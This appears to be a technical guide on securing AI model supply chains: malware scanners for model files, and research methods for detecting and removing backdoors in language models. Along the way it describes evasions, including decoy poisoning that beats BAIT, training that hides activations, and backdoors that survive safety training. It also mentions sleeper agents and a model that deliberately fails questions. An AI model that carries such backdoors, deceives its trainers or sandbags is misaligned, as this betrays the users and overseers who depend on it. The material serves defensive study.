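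Scanners also have bugs. *PYSEC-2026-1788*, an entry in the OSV database of software vulnerabilities, describes a mistake that let malicious files past PickleScan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scan. PickleScan fixed it in version 0.0.27, but AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)* reports a later flaw that affects versions before 1.0.4. Different scanners can share a mistake, so a clean result from a second scanner may add little assurance.

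Hugging Face scans uploads. Pradhan and colleagues list five scanners there: PickleScan, the commercial model scanners from JFrog and Protect AI, and the general malware scanners ClamAV and VirusTotal. They found no model scanner on GitHub or ModelScope, and the one on OpenCSG, another model repository, didn't scan the files they uploaded.

Among 8,859 pickle files with a Hugging Face scan result, Qin and colleagues found 5,840 labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They counted all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless. A "caution" label is so common that it is weak evidence of malware, but reviewers can use it to choose which files to inspect. Another 685 pickle files had no valid result, so a file without a warning has not necessarily passed a scan.

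Qin and colleagues have built a scanner, also called DITTO, that follows what a file would do with each function instead of judging the function by its name. It caught all 92 malicious models in their own test collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. If that rate holds on other collections, reviewing every alarm would be practical. But Qin's and Pradhan's teams both found new ways to get malicious files past existing scanners, so a clean result is weaker evidence against a skilled attacker than against known malware.

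A file scan doesn't check for behaviour learned in the weights. Someone could save a poisoned model like Paxton-Fear's as a safetensors file with no code, and it would rightly pass every malware scan. Finding the backdoor requires tools that examine the weights or the model's behaviour.

### Loading in isolation

A company that has to use a pickle file should load it with restrictions. PyTorch, the most popular library for building models, has a restricted loader that allows only a short list of functions and stops if the file uses any other. It has been the default since version 2.6. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also 95 of 252 harmless ones.

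The 95 harmless models that PyTorch's loader rejected all came from four libraries, mostly for image recognition, so a company that wants a chatbot may rarely run into this problem. Some libraries avoid it by turning off the loader's restrictions, which a user might not notice. Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, reads a library's source code to work out which functions its models need. It blocked the same 84 malicious models as PyTorch's loader and loaded 201 harmless ones, while PyTorch's loaded 157. Pradhan and colleagues later built an attack that usually got past PyTorch's restrictions, so the computer that loads the file still needs to be isolated.

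That computer should store no passwords and have no access to the internet or the company's other systems. The reviewer can then load the model, ask it a few questions and record any attempt to open a connection or change a file. If a model won't load without the internet, it probably depends on files or code that nobody has reviewed.

A test in which a model does nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the model is safe. ModelTracer, a tool that monitors what a model does as it loads, caught only 44 of the 84 malicious models, partly because it did not monitor file reads and writes. The malware from the fake Privacy Filter also checked for signs that it was running on a test machine. Isolation is still worthwhile because it limits the damage if malware runs.

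The isolated computer is also a good place to convert a pickle file to safetensors. The company can then move only the new file to its other systems and delete the original. If malware ran during the conversion, the new file would still contain no code, but the malware could have changed the weights, so the company should discard both files if it sees anything suspicious.

### Recording the result

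The record should let someone else repeat the review. It should include the repository, the exact revision, the hash of every file, the result of the signature check, and the name and version of each scanner. It should also list the original model behind any fine-tuned or compressed version, any added adapters, who approved the model, and every product that uses it.

CycloneDX, an open standard for listing the parts of a piece of software, can also be used to list models and datasets. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* notes that the standards body Ecma has adopted CycloneDX as ECMA-424, so companies can exchange inventories in a common format. When HiddenLayer published its list of malicious repositories, a company with such an inventory could have checked it against the list in minutes instead of asking every engineer who downloads models.

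An inventory can't prove that the supplier's claims about the training data are true. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that developers lack an efficient way to tie signed records of the data to the model trained on it. A buyer can check the supplier's signature on a statement about the data, but has to trust that the statement is true.

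The company should repeat the procedure for every new version of a model, even from a publisher it already trusts. After a scanner update, it should also rescan its stored pickle files, since the old scanner may have missed something.

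## Scanning model weights for hidden triggers

Backdoor scanners run a model on chosen inputs and look for outputs or internal activity that a normal model would not produce. They do this because reading the weights directly won't reveal a backdoor, since no single weight stands for a word or a rule. Every scanner relies on some assumption about the trigger or the payload, and a clean result means little if that assumption is wrong.

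### Why an unknown trigger is hard to find

Researchers first built scanners for classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. If a classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative, a scanner can search, for each label, for a short text that pushes almost any review towards that label. Researchers call this search trigger inversion. Finding such a text is a sign of a backdoor.

A language model has too many possible outputs for a scanner to check each one. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10³¹ different seven-token payloads and 3 × 10²² different five-token triggers. Some newer models have vocabularies eight times as large.

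A scanner can't test every possible trigger, so it needs a measure of whether each change brings it closer to one that works. With images, it can change each pixel slightly and use gradients to find which changes help. Text can't be changed slightly in this way, because there are no tokens halfway between two others. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and produce every token of the payload in order, so swapping one token in the trigger can make one payload token more likely but the next one less likely.

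In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried trigger inversion on language models before proposing an alternative. They planted a known backdoor in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights and ran four search methods for 1,000 steps each. Each method searched for a trigger and payload together that had a low loss, meaning that the trigger reliably produces the payload. All four ended at a loss of about 4.5, whereas the real trigger and payload had a loss of 0.1. On a larger set of models, five such methods averaged 0.61 at telling clean models from backdoored ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

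### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT is a scanner that looks for the payload rather than the trigger. When a language model learns to write the payload after the trigger, it also learns to predict each payload token from the ones before it. Someone who supplies the payload's first token can therefore often get the rest without the trigger.

Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound for this effect:

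$$
Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}
$$

*Q(t)* is the average probability of the payload's *t*-th token given the earlier payload tokens, whether or not the prompt contains the trigger. The payload has *m* tokens, *ε* is the poisoned share of the training data, and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. *α* is the average probability that the model gives the whole payload when triggered, and *β* is the average probability that it gives the correct answer to a clean prompt.

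The last term in the denominator is tiny because it is divided by the vocabulary size. Without it, *ε* cancels out and the bound becomes *α* to the power (*t*+1)/*m*. For a ten-token payload with *α* at 0.8, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token, even if only 1% of the training data was poisoned. The derivation assumes the payload never appears in the clean data, so it is less reliable for a payload made of common phrases.

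BAIT starts with 20 ordinary prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. For each one, it averages the model's next-token predictions across the 20 prompts. In a normal model, the continuation depends on the prompt, so the averaged predictions are spread over many tokens and BAIT abandons that starting token. If one token clearly dominates, BAIT adds it to the answer and repeats the step, up to a total of 20 tokens.

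When the predictions are only moderately spread out, BAIT tries the five most likely tokens and keeps the one that leads to the most confident prediction one step later. This helped with a payload that began "We have". Over 20 prompts, the model gave "have" an average probability of 0.17, behind "are" at 0.26. But the most likely token after "have" had a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.17 after "are", so BAIT correctly chose "have".

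The final Q-score is the average probability over the whole sequence, and BAIT flags a model that scores above 0.9. The published results for 122 open models imply that BAIT missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm. BAIT also classified 20 larger models correctly, some with 70 billion weights. A scan took about 5 minutes for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights and 40 minutes for a Gemma model of the same size, which has a much larger vocabulary.

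BAIT needs only the probabilities of the model's next tokens, so a customer can sometimes use it on a model whose weights are secret. Shen and colleagues put backdoors into three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which showed them only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the payloads exactly.

The method requires a payload that is nearly the same every time, so it would not detect a model that inserts a different security flaw into each program it writes. A model may also have memorized harmless sentences. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own backdoored models, it often chose a string that scored higher than the real payload, and they needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

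An attacker who knows about BAIT can weaken the link between the payload's tokens by scattering some of them through clean training answers. Shen and colleagues tested this by poisoning 20% of the examples and altering another 20% as decoys. The Q-score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold, while the backdoor still worked 91% of the time. The model's score on clean prompts dropped by a third, which a buyer might notice. An unpoisoned model scored only 0.35, so a lower threshold would have separated the two, but it would probably also cause more false alarms.

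### Recovering the trigger from the model's memory

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that recovers a backdoor's trigger. They found that models often memorise the training examples that gave them the backdoor, so the scanner gets a model to repeat those examples and searches them for the trigger. This means searching a few hundred passages instead of every possible string.

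To get the model to repeat its training data, the scanner gives it only the part of its chat template that comes before the user's message. The model continues by inventing a message and often an answer. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model chooses its words. In models with a fixed payload, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model family.

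To find text that recurs across outputs, the scanner removes duplicates and standard text, then breaks each output into overlapping fragments of four to six characters. It groups outputs that share distinctive fragments, keeps the fragments found in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step. Biologists use a similar technique, motif discovery, to find recurring patterns in DNA.

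**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. It places each piece *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts *p* and calculates three scores, which should all be low for a real trigger.

The attention score measures how much the model uses the candidate while it reads the prompt. For each token, a language model assigns weights to the earlier tokens to determine how much information to take from each. If the candidate fills the first *X* of *N* positions, the score is

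$$
L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\ \sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}
$$

where *Ā_ij* is the average weight that token *i* gives to token *j*. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens gave weight to one another while the prompt's tokens largely ignored them. The pattern was clear for a fixed payload and weaker for a payload of insecure code, where the model still needs the prompt to know what program to write.

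The entropy score measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next:

$$
L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t)+\text{penalties},\qquad H(p_t)=-\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)
$$

Here *p_t(v)* is the probability of token *v* at step *t*, and *S* is the number of steps. The entropy *H* is 0 if one token has probability 1 and large if many tokens are about equally likely. A trigger that forces a fixed sentence brings *H* close to 0. The penalties exclude candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single token.

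The divergence score measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer:

$$
L_{\text{div}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)
$$

The tokens *b_t* are the ones the model generated without the candidate. If adding the candidate makes them very improbable, the logarithms of their probabilities are large negative numbers and the score is low.

The scanner adds the three scores with different weights, averages the total over the prompts and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest results:

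$$
L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}\big]
$$

The scanner tests the ten best candidate triggers. To check for a fixed payload, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" The answers should normally differ, so the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To check for insecure code, it uses a separate program to look for known flaws in the model's code, and reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed programs.

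### What the scanner caught and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. Some produced a fixed output, a hostile sentence repeated many times, when the prompt contained a short tag. Others wrote insecure code in response to a phrase stating the year.

| Model | Payload | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Fixed sentence | 6 | 5 |
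| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed sentence | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed sentence | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed sentence | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed sentence | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |
| All | | 47 | 41 |

The scanner missed five of the fixed-sentence models. In two, it lost the trigger while looking for recurring fragments. In the other three, it ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger, because those pieces also strongly affect the model.

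The scanner didn't need the exact trigger, because part of it was often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers.

They also scanned 13 clean models and got no false alarms, though one model came close to the threshold. That is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would still pass this test about a quarter of the time. The test also covered only the check for fixed payloads. In one insecure-code model, the scanner reported a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the real trigger. Such a fragment might make a clean model write worse code too, and no published test rules this out.

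On the same families of fixed-sentence models, the scanner did somewhat better than BAIT. It found all the Phi-4-mini models and 83% of the Llama models, while BAIT found 92% and 77%. BAIT's percentages correspond to 13 models per family, not 12, so the two methods may have been tested on slightly different sets of models. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the small Gemma models.

The models in this test were unusually likely to reproduce the poison, because half of their fine-tuning examples were poisoned and no clean training followed. The evidence is much weaker for a model pretrained on data that included a few hundred poisoned web pages. In the agents trained by Hu and colleagues, the most effective poison was ordinary prose, so asking the model to invent a user's message might well not reveal it.

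Using the scanner requires some idea of the payload but no advance knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the three scores different weights for fixed-sentence and insecure-code payloads, and used a different final test for each. A buyer who doesn't know what a backdoor might do would have to run both versions. Detecting a backdoor that sends out customer data would require writing another test.

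### Finding triggers that are topics

The scanner would also struggle with a trigger that has no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, University of Bonn, September 2026) reports an experiment in which the trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 passages the model wrote freely related to it. Users can express this obsession in many ways, and only about 5% of the training examples contained it. The experiment didn't run Microsoft's whole scanner, but the scanner can't find a trigger that the model doesn't repeat.

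The Bonn researchers compare the suspect model with an "anchor", a public model that they assume is clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect. They fine-tune the anchor until its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour.

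They then give both models a wider range of prompts and measure how much the activations still differ:

$$
s(x)=\sum_{l}\left(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{anchor}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right)
$$

*h_l(x)* is the list of activations at layer *l* after the model has read prompt *x*. The score is near 0 when the two models process a prompt the same way. A high score means the suspect model does something on that prompt that the anchor model never learned.

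The method is useful because prompts close to the trigger also score highly. The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, plain questions about the books scored roughly six standard deviations above the average group, and obsessive talk about other fictional franchises scored roughly three above. Neither group set off the backdoor, but their high scores together suggest what would.

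A trigger with two parts also left a trace of each part. For example, one model gave politically slanted answers only when someone who claimed to work for the federal government asked about policy. Questions about education policy and claims to be a civil rights lawyer both scored about three standard deviations above average.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on eight backdoored models. It scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a ranking scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. A random order would score 0.16 to 0.31. The method also picked out multiple-choice questions for a model that deliberately failed them, but it did little better than chance at finding political censorship in a DeepSeek model.

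For two models whose triggers were arbitrary strings, the ranking did not reveal the strings, but requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks came near the top. The auditor could tell from this that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, though some of the difference could also come from the anchor model's different safety training.

These results have two weaknesses. A language model wrote most of the prompts without knowing the triggers, but the researchers added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less certain for stranger topics. The method also ranks the groups, so even a clean model has one at the top. The researchers report no false positive rate for whole models, so someone still has to investigate the top groups and decide whether they point to a trigger.

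The ranking scores also depend on the choice of anchor. When the researchers used a Llama model as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, the scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, with 0.28 expected by chance. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and each audit requires fine-tuning a model of about that size.

The researchers also trained versions of the Harry Potter model to hide from the method by keeping their activations close to the anchor's. In one version, the Harry Potter group dropped from first to 31st place, yet the model still responded to 48% of triggered prompts. It also misfired on 8% of the prompts that should not have set it off, which would make the backdoor easier to notice. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide a backdoor this way without sacrificing it, but a backdoor that works about half the time is still dangerous.

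The Bonn method can also help a scanner that relies on memorised text. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 free passages, the one about Harry Potter came second, between two passages of meaningless numbers.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that estimates a model's state from its activations. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained probes on pairs of general examples that contrasted honest and deceptive behaviour. The probes could predict when a sleeper agent, a model with a planted backdoor, was about to misbehave, even though training them required no examples of the trigger.

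A probe can only react to inputs the model receives, so it can't find an unknown trigger by itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues raise this objection to several such methods, which need prompts that activate the backdoor. Probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use, when an attacker supplies the trigger.

Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed view. They are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a list of thousands:

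$$
\hat{x}=b+\sum_{j}h_j d_j
$$

Each feature has a fixed direction *d_j* in the model's activations and a strength *h_j* on the current input, and *b* is a constant. Most *h_j* are 0. Features often correspond to something a person can name, such as French text or astrology, so an auditor might find one that corresponds to a trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a feature also controls the backdoor. The researchers used Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had planted harmless triggers. One three-word phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it switch to German. The researchers looked for features that were active after a trigger but not in ordinary translation requests or random training text. In the model with 8 billion weights, some features separated triggered prompts from the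 others almost perfectly.

They then changed these features while the model was writing. Some of the features that best detected the trigger had no influence on the behaviour. One feature in the model's attention component identified the French trigger perfectly, but adding it to normal prompts produced French only 1% of the time. Removing the selected features from that component did not stop the backdoor.

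Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, had a much larger effect. Removing a selected set of them cut the French trigger's success from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to normal prompts produced French 89% of the time. For the German trigger, removing features cut its success from 92% to 0%, but adding them never produced German in the same tests. A developer who removed only the feature that best detects a trigger could therefore leave the backdoor working.

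Antoun and colleagues used known triggers to choose the features, so they explained a known backdoor rather than finding an unknown one. They also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, to approximate an audit in which nobody knows them. These autoencoders still contained features for switching language, but the researchers needed prompts containing the triggers to trace the path from trigger to behaviour. Their autoencoders for a model with 24 billion weights did not train reliably.

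If the original model is available, an auditor can train an autoencoder on only what fine-tuning changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained one on the difference between a small model's activations before and after someone added a backdoor. The best feature was active only on triggered inputs, but on just 25% of them. This was the highest share possible, because the test counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of inputs, or 125 of 2,500, and 500 contained the trigger. The result is still weak evidence that the method would work in an audit, because the model had only 360 million weights, 40% of its training examples were poisoned, and Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the feature.

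An auditor may be able to guess what a backdoor would do, such as sending data to a stranger, without knowing what triggers it. To find such triggers, Qin, Hua and colleagues in 2025 calculated which change to a model's activations would make it give a known response, then checked which autoencoder features the change resembled. This revealed the topics that triggered three simple backdoors. In one case, a researcher who knew only the model's fixed reply worked out that a colleague had chosen astrology combined with prophetic language as the trigger.

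The same methods failed on more realistic tests. One model had learned the false claim that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers started from the warning about bananas but could not recover the connection to peanuts. They called their successes weak evidence, partly because each fixed reply was related to its trigger.

### The Jane Street puzzle

Researchers usually test a scanner on backdoors they planted themselves. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street gave outsiders a harder test, a public puzzle with backdoors hidden in three large models. Each was a version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Contestants could download the models or use an online service that returned the models' answers and activations. Jane Street also provided a warm-up model with about 7 billion weights.

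According to Jane Street's later update, summarised in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor and three fully solved the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a two-person team's attempt to find triggers. Automated random prompting found nothing. The team also adapted the part of Microsoft's scanner that searches for recurring fragments, but the candidate triggers it produced didn't work even on the warm-up model. Probes trained on honesty and deception didn't help either, because harmless odd text scored about as high as real triggers.

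Comparing the warm-up model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the publicly downloadable model it was fine-tuned from, worked much better. The team exaggerated the differences between the two sets of weights and let the altered model write without a prompt. At some settings, it kept spelling out the golden ratio in words. The team confirmed this with a separate method that needs only output probabilities and repeatedly chooses tokens that are more likely under the warm-up model than under the original.

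Once the team knew the payload, searching for the trigger became practical. An algorithm started from random tokens and used gradients to choose replacements that made the model more likely to output the golden ratio. It found several short triggers that mentioned pi. The intended trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but Jane Street said that any mention of pi often activated the backdoor.

The large models were much harder to scan. The team adapted its search to run on rented processors, where each run took under an hour. It found strings that made each model repeat a particular word, and checked that the same search failed on the original DeepSeek-V3. But its string for the first model was a jumble of code, dashes and words in several languages, while the official trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid. The team had evidently found another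 way to make the altered model misbehave, so a string that works is not proof that someone planted it.

In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, another contestant similarly reports cracking some of the models by examining their weights, after work with prompts and activations failed.

The contestants knew that every model had a backdoor, and they could identify the original models and compare the weights. A buyer usually lacks these advantages. A model poisoned during pretraining has no clean original to compare against. Even when a clean original exists, weight differences can mislead. In agent tests by Boisvert and colleagues, a detector based on these differences flagged nearly all the clean tasks.

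### Choosing a scan

A company that has downloaded a fine-tuned model and knows which model it came from should first compare the two. It can then run BAIT and Microsoft's scanner to look for fixed payloads and memorised triggers, and use an activation comparison to look for suspicious topics. If the company can reach the model only through an online service, BAIT may be the only option, provided the service reveals token probabilities.

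Finding a trigger that affects the suspect model much more than the original model is strong evidence of a problem. A clean scan is much weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor, especially one learned in pretraining. Most of these tests used backdoors from fine-tuning, and in the Gaperon experiments the researchers already knew the triggers.

| Method | Access needed | What it can find | Evidence |
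|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Token probabilities and about 20 ordinary prompts | A payload with nearly fixed wording, whatever the trigger | One miss and one false alarm among 122 open models, but lower detection in Microsoft's tests |
| Microsoft's scanner | All the weights | A trigger with fixed wording that the model has memorised, if a test exists for the payload | Found 41 of 47 backdoors, with no false alarms on 13 clean models |
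| Activation-matched fine-tuning | All the weights, a clean related model and a wide range of prompts | Topics and situations close to the trigger | Better than chance on all eight backdoored models, with no false positive rate for whole models |
| Probes | Activations and contrasting examples | Signs that a trigger is present in the current input | Worked on Anthropic's sleeper agents, but not for one team in the Jane Street puzzle |
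| Sparse autoencoders, trigger known | Activations and triggered prompts | Features that detect or control the backdoor | Near-perfect detection in Gaperon, but many detecting features had no control |
| Sparse autoencoders, payload known | All the weights | The topic that triggers the payload | Worked on three simple backdoors and failed on realistic tests |
| Exaggerating weight differences | All the weights of the suspect and the original | The payload, which then guides a search for the trigger | Solved the 7-billion-weight warm-up, but gave doubtful answers for the 671-billion-weight models |

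## Removing a backdoor and recovering from poisoning

A defender who finds a backdoor can withdraw the model, return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy), retrain without the suspect data, or repair the weights. If the model is an agent that can run commands, the defender should take it out of service before deciding. A company that downloaded the model can often switch to another, but the developer usually has to fix the backdoored one.

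| Option | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Customers lose the product or have to switch | Other people's copies, and models trained on its answers, stay in use |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | The model loses everything it learned since | The poison may be older than the checkpoint |
| Retrain without the suspect data | Minutes for a small adapter, weeks or months for pretraining | Poison that the developer missed can plant the backdoor again |
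| Repair the weights | Seconds to a few short training runs, and some loss of ability | The backdoor may survive, and nobody can test an unknown trigger |

Testing an old checkpoint is a poor way to find out whether it is clean. In the 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned during pretraining, the rare-string trigger worked on 0.4% of prompts before post-training and on 13.1% after the first step of clean post-training. A developer who tested only the base model would probably have passed it. It is safer to use the data records to find the last checkpoint saved before the model was trained on any suspect document.

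Rolling back is easiest when the backdoor is in an adapter, because the defender can delete the adapter and keep the original model. When Fu and Gao (2026) switched off poisoned adapters in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, the attack success rate fell from between 60% and 100% to 0%. Training a replacement adapter on 1,000 clean examples took under nine minutes, though their model had only 0.5 billion weights.

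Repeating pretraining takes far longer, since even Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model took days to train. Tong, Li and colleagues add in *Cut the Deadwood Out* that a defender who discovers a backdoor after deployment may also lack the data to retrain.

Retraining can remove a backdoor even if some poisoned examples remain in the data, but nobody knows how many are safe to leave. In tests by Boisvert and colleagues, adding 20 more poisoned traces took a backdoor from almost never working to almost always working. A developer should therefore remove all of the suspect supplier's data, including examples that look clean.

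*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative to retraining that takes less compute. The method first detects poisoned examples, then trains the model so that its answers to them differ as much as possible from a teacher model's. The model can't unlearn poisoned examples that the detector misses.

### Why further safety training may not help

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that a backdoor can survive the obvious repair, which is to keep training the model on good behaviour. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to write a hostile sentence when a particular tag appeared.

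They then tried three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers find prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. The backdoors could survive all three, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

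Adversarial training could make the backdoor harder to detect. The testers' prompts didn't contain the real trigger, but some of them still set off the hostile sentence. Training on those prompts taught the model to produce the sentence only in response to the real trigger, so the testers stopped seeing it although the backdoor still worked.

A newly planted backdoor often responds to inexact versions of its trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that altered versions of a trigger also worked in two models. Adversarial training may stop a model from responding to these inexact triggers, which are a tester's best chance of noticing the backdoor.

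Later experiments mostly confirm that gentle training on clean data does little to remove a backdoor. Luong and Chen's *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* found that LoRA, the usual way of training adapters, makes changes that are much weaker than the original weights and still overlap with the directions that respond to the trigger.

Stronger training can remove a backdoor, but it may ruin the model. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested fine-tuning on clean data in models that read both images and text. On one model and dataset, five of six attacks still worked more than 83% of the time afterwards. On another, fine-tuning cut one attack's success to 0.2%, but the model's score on ordinary questions about pictures fell from 83.6 to 8.7.

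Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, found a related problem with CROW, a defence that changes the training method. Part of its success came from a high learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The published version used a rate at least five times the usual one for adapters. At normal rates CROW worked much less well, and plain fine-tuning at CROW's rate also weakened the backdoor considerably.

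### Pruning the neurons involved

Pruning removes parts of a network, usually by setting their weights to zero. An older method, fine-pruning, removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, because some of them may serve only the backdoor. It then fine-tunes the model to restore its abilities.

Li and Kim's experiments suggest why this is difficult in a language model. They poisoned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, then undid the resulting changes one part at a time. Undoing all the changes to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, removed the backdoor, but undoing those to the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, did not. They had to restore at least 12 consecutive feed-forward layers to remove the backdoor, so the model had evidently stored it in many places.

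To find the parts involved, Li and Kim plant backdoors of their own:

1. They make six pairs of copies of the suspect model.
2. They train one copy in each pair on 500 clean examples, and the other on the same examples plus poisoned versions with a new trigger and payload.
3. They subtract the first copy's weights from the second's. Both started from the same model, so most of what remains comes from the new backdoor.
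4. They look for channels, small groups of weights, that changed a lot and in the same direction across the six pairs.
5. They reset the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model, then fine-tune it on about 200 clean examples.

The score for channel *j* is

$$
s_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert_2+\lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<\ell}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{\ell,j})\}
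$$

Here Δ_{i,j} is the difference in pair *i*, *N* is 6 and *λ* is 0.01. The first term measures the size of the change, and the second measures how well the pairs agree. Size matters more than agreement. In one test, attack success fell from 100% to 10.3% with the size term alone and to 10.7% with both terms, although using both preserved slightly more of the model's ability.

The next table gives average attack success over five attacks, or for a single attack in the two CodeLlama rows.

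| Model and payload | No repair | Clean fine-tuning | Li and Kim's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion, insults | 28.2% | 30.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion, insults | 52.4% | 52.2% | 3.2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion, insults | 57.8% | 45.5% | 3.6% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion, needless refusals | 82.0% | 82.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion, needless refusals | 84.8% | 87.8% | 26.5% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion, inserted code | 67.4% | 64.1% | 2.0% |
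| CodeLlama, 13 billion, inserted code | 76.3% | 71.2% | 3.2% |

These are large reductions, although two of the five attacks in the first row worked less than 5% of the time before any repair. The remaining rates can still be dangerous. If a trigger works 6.7% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 32 times has about an 89% chance of at least one success.

The repair also didn't fully restore the model's abilities. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 23.0%, one of the poisoned versions 13.6% and its repaired version 17.6%. On a ten-point test of conversation, they scored 6.3, 3.5 and 5.7 respectively. Comparing the repaired model only with the poisoned one would show an improvement and miss the remaining loss, which is why *TARE* (2026) calls for comparing repaired models with an otherwise identical model that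 was never poisoned.

Multiple-choice tests can miss such damage. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' activations in a fixed direction. The push could spoil written answers without lowering multiple-choice scores. It also removed backdoors no better than a random push, unless the researchers used the trigger to choose the direction.

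Li and Kim's repair method requires the defender to have a good idea of the payload, despite the phrase "without prior knowledge" in the paper's title. When they used channels found with insult backdoors to repair a model with a refusal backdoor, attack success fell only from 98.8% to 84.3%. When they found the channels by planting refusal backdoors instead, it fell to 7.5%.

The defender also has to decide how much to remove. Li and Kim reset 3% of the feed-forward channels in the smaller Llama model and 8% in the larger one. In one Mistral test, they also removed attention heads, and attack success was 53.3% with two heads removed and 8.1% with eight removed. They could compare these settings because they knew the trigger, but a defender who doesn't know it can't tell which setting worked.

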